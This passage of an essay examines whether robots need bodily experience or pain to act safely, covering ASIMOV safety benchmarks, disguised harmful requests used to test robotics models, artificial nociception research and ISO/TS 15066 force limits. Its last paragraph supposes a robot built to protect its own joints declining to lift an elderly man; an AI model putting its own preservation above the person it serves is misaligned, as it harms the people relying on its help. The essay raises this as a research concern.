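Only the pictures of objects in ASIMOV-2.0 concerned the robot's own body, and the models did badly on them. In one example, a robot with a simple clamp couldn't lift anything that would swing out of its grip, and all the leading models chose an unsafe place to grasp. Someone who has carried a frying pan by the tip of its handle would probably not make this mistake.

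Jindal and colleagues nevertheless reduced such errors without giving a model any experience of dropping things. They added 200 artificial pictures to the training of a robotics model, each with a stated limit and a worked answer. Each answer listed every object in the picture, marked which ones broke the limit, and then pointed to the ones that didn't. In a further stage of training, they penalized responses that pointed to a forbidden object. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the leading models, and its written reasoning became about half as long.

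More recent benchmarks test conduct as well as recognition. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, points out tasks it can't do and asks a person for help. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports better results on following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, and describes a humanoid that halts when someone comes close. In November, Google DeepMind added hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the robotics model ER 2.

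Some of the safeguards that keep robots from hurting people don't involve a concept of harm. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, from reasoning about consequences down to basic collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can stop a robot before it hits a patient without distinguishing the patient from a filing cabinet.

None of these studies compared bodily data with text about injury. That comparison would require training two copies of a model, one on extra text about injuries and the other on recordings from people's bodies, such as skin pressure, muscle tension and heart rate, as they sat in different chairs. If the second copy did better on an unfamiliar chair, the recordings would have provided something the text had not. The model would still have learned from data about other people's bodies, much as it learns from text other people wrote.

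Industry already uses simpler bodily data. An international standard for robots that work beside people, ISO/TS 15066, limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. The limits draw on experiments in which volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt. A robot can stay within these limits without having felt anything, because they express the volunteers' reports of pain as numbers.

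### Robots with a sense of pain

Other engineers have tried to give robots damage signals. In people, nerve endings called nociceptors respond to stimuli strong enough to injure, and artificial nociception copies this function with sensors and circuits. In 2016, Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin presented a robot arm that sorted contact with its fingertip into light, moderate and severe "pain". The arm drew back after light contact and then resumed its work, but after severe contact it switched to a passive mode to prevent further damage. In 2022, Ravinder Dahiya's team at the University of Glasgow described an electronic skin that let a robot hand learn to pull away from a jab in the palm.

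In 2019, the roboticist Minoru Asada proposed that a nervous system for pain could help robots develop empathy, morality and even conscious minds. A robot would first experience its own pain and later share the pain of others, through a mechanism like mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal perform the same action. Asada's team has built a childlike robot head that can wince and has skin sensors that distinguish a gentle touch from a hard blow.

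The experiments on the arm and the electronic skin measured whether a machine detects damage and protects itself. They did not test whether detecting damage leads it to treat others better, and neither does a robot's wince. Asada's idea that morality could develop from pain is therefore still a hypothesis. To treat others better, a robot that felt pain would presumably also need the kind of coupling that led Yoshida and Man's simulated agents to feed a partner.

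A robot's own pain could also mislead it. Jindal and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not hand a child a hot cup of coffee. Metal fingers can hold the cup without damage, so a robot that judged heat by its own sensors would conclude that the coffee was harmless. Engineers could set the sensors to react at the temperature that burns a child, but then the useful information would come from what people know about children's skin, not from the robot's body.

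### A body that can break

Damage sensors alone don't give a robot anything at stake. If the humanoid at the Mercedes-Benz factory breaks an arm, engineers can fit a new one and load the same model, which may also be running on other robots. When the simulated humanoid falls over, the model loses points and starts the next episode with a new body. The weight limit in ASIMOV-2.0 isn't a real limit in Zare's sense either, because a model that ignores it doesn't strain a motor.

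Damage can affect what a robot is able to do without mattering to the robot itself. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues described a six-legged robot that could find a new way of walking in less than two minutes after losing a leg. But the researchers had chosen its goal, which was to walk fast, and it did nothing to protect its remaining legs.

Engineers could give a robot something closer to a living body's stakes by making damage permanent and letting the robot give up other goals to avoid it. This would test the part of having a body that cameras, hands and pain sensors don't provide, but it might not make the robot better at caring for people. For example, lifting an old man out of a deep armchair strains the lifter's joints, so a robot designed to protect its joints would have a reason not to lift him.
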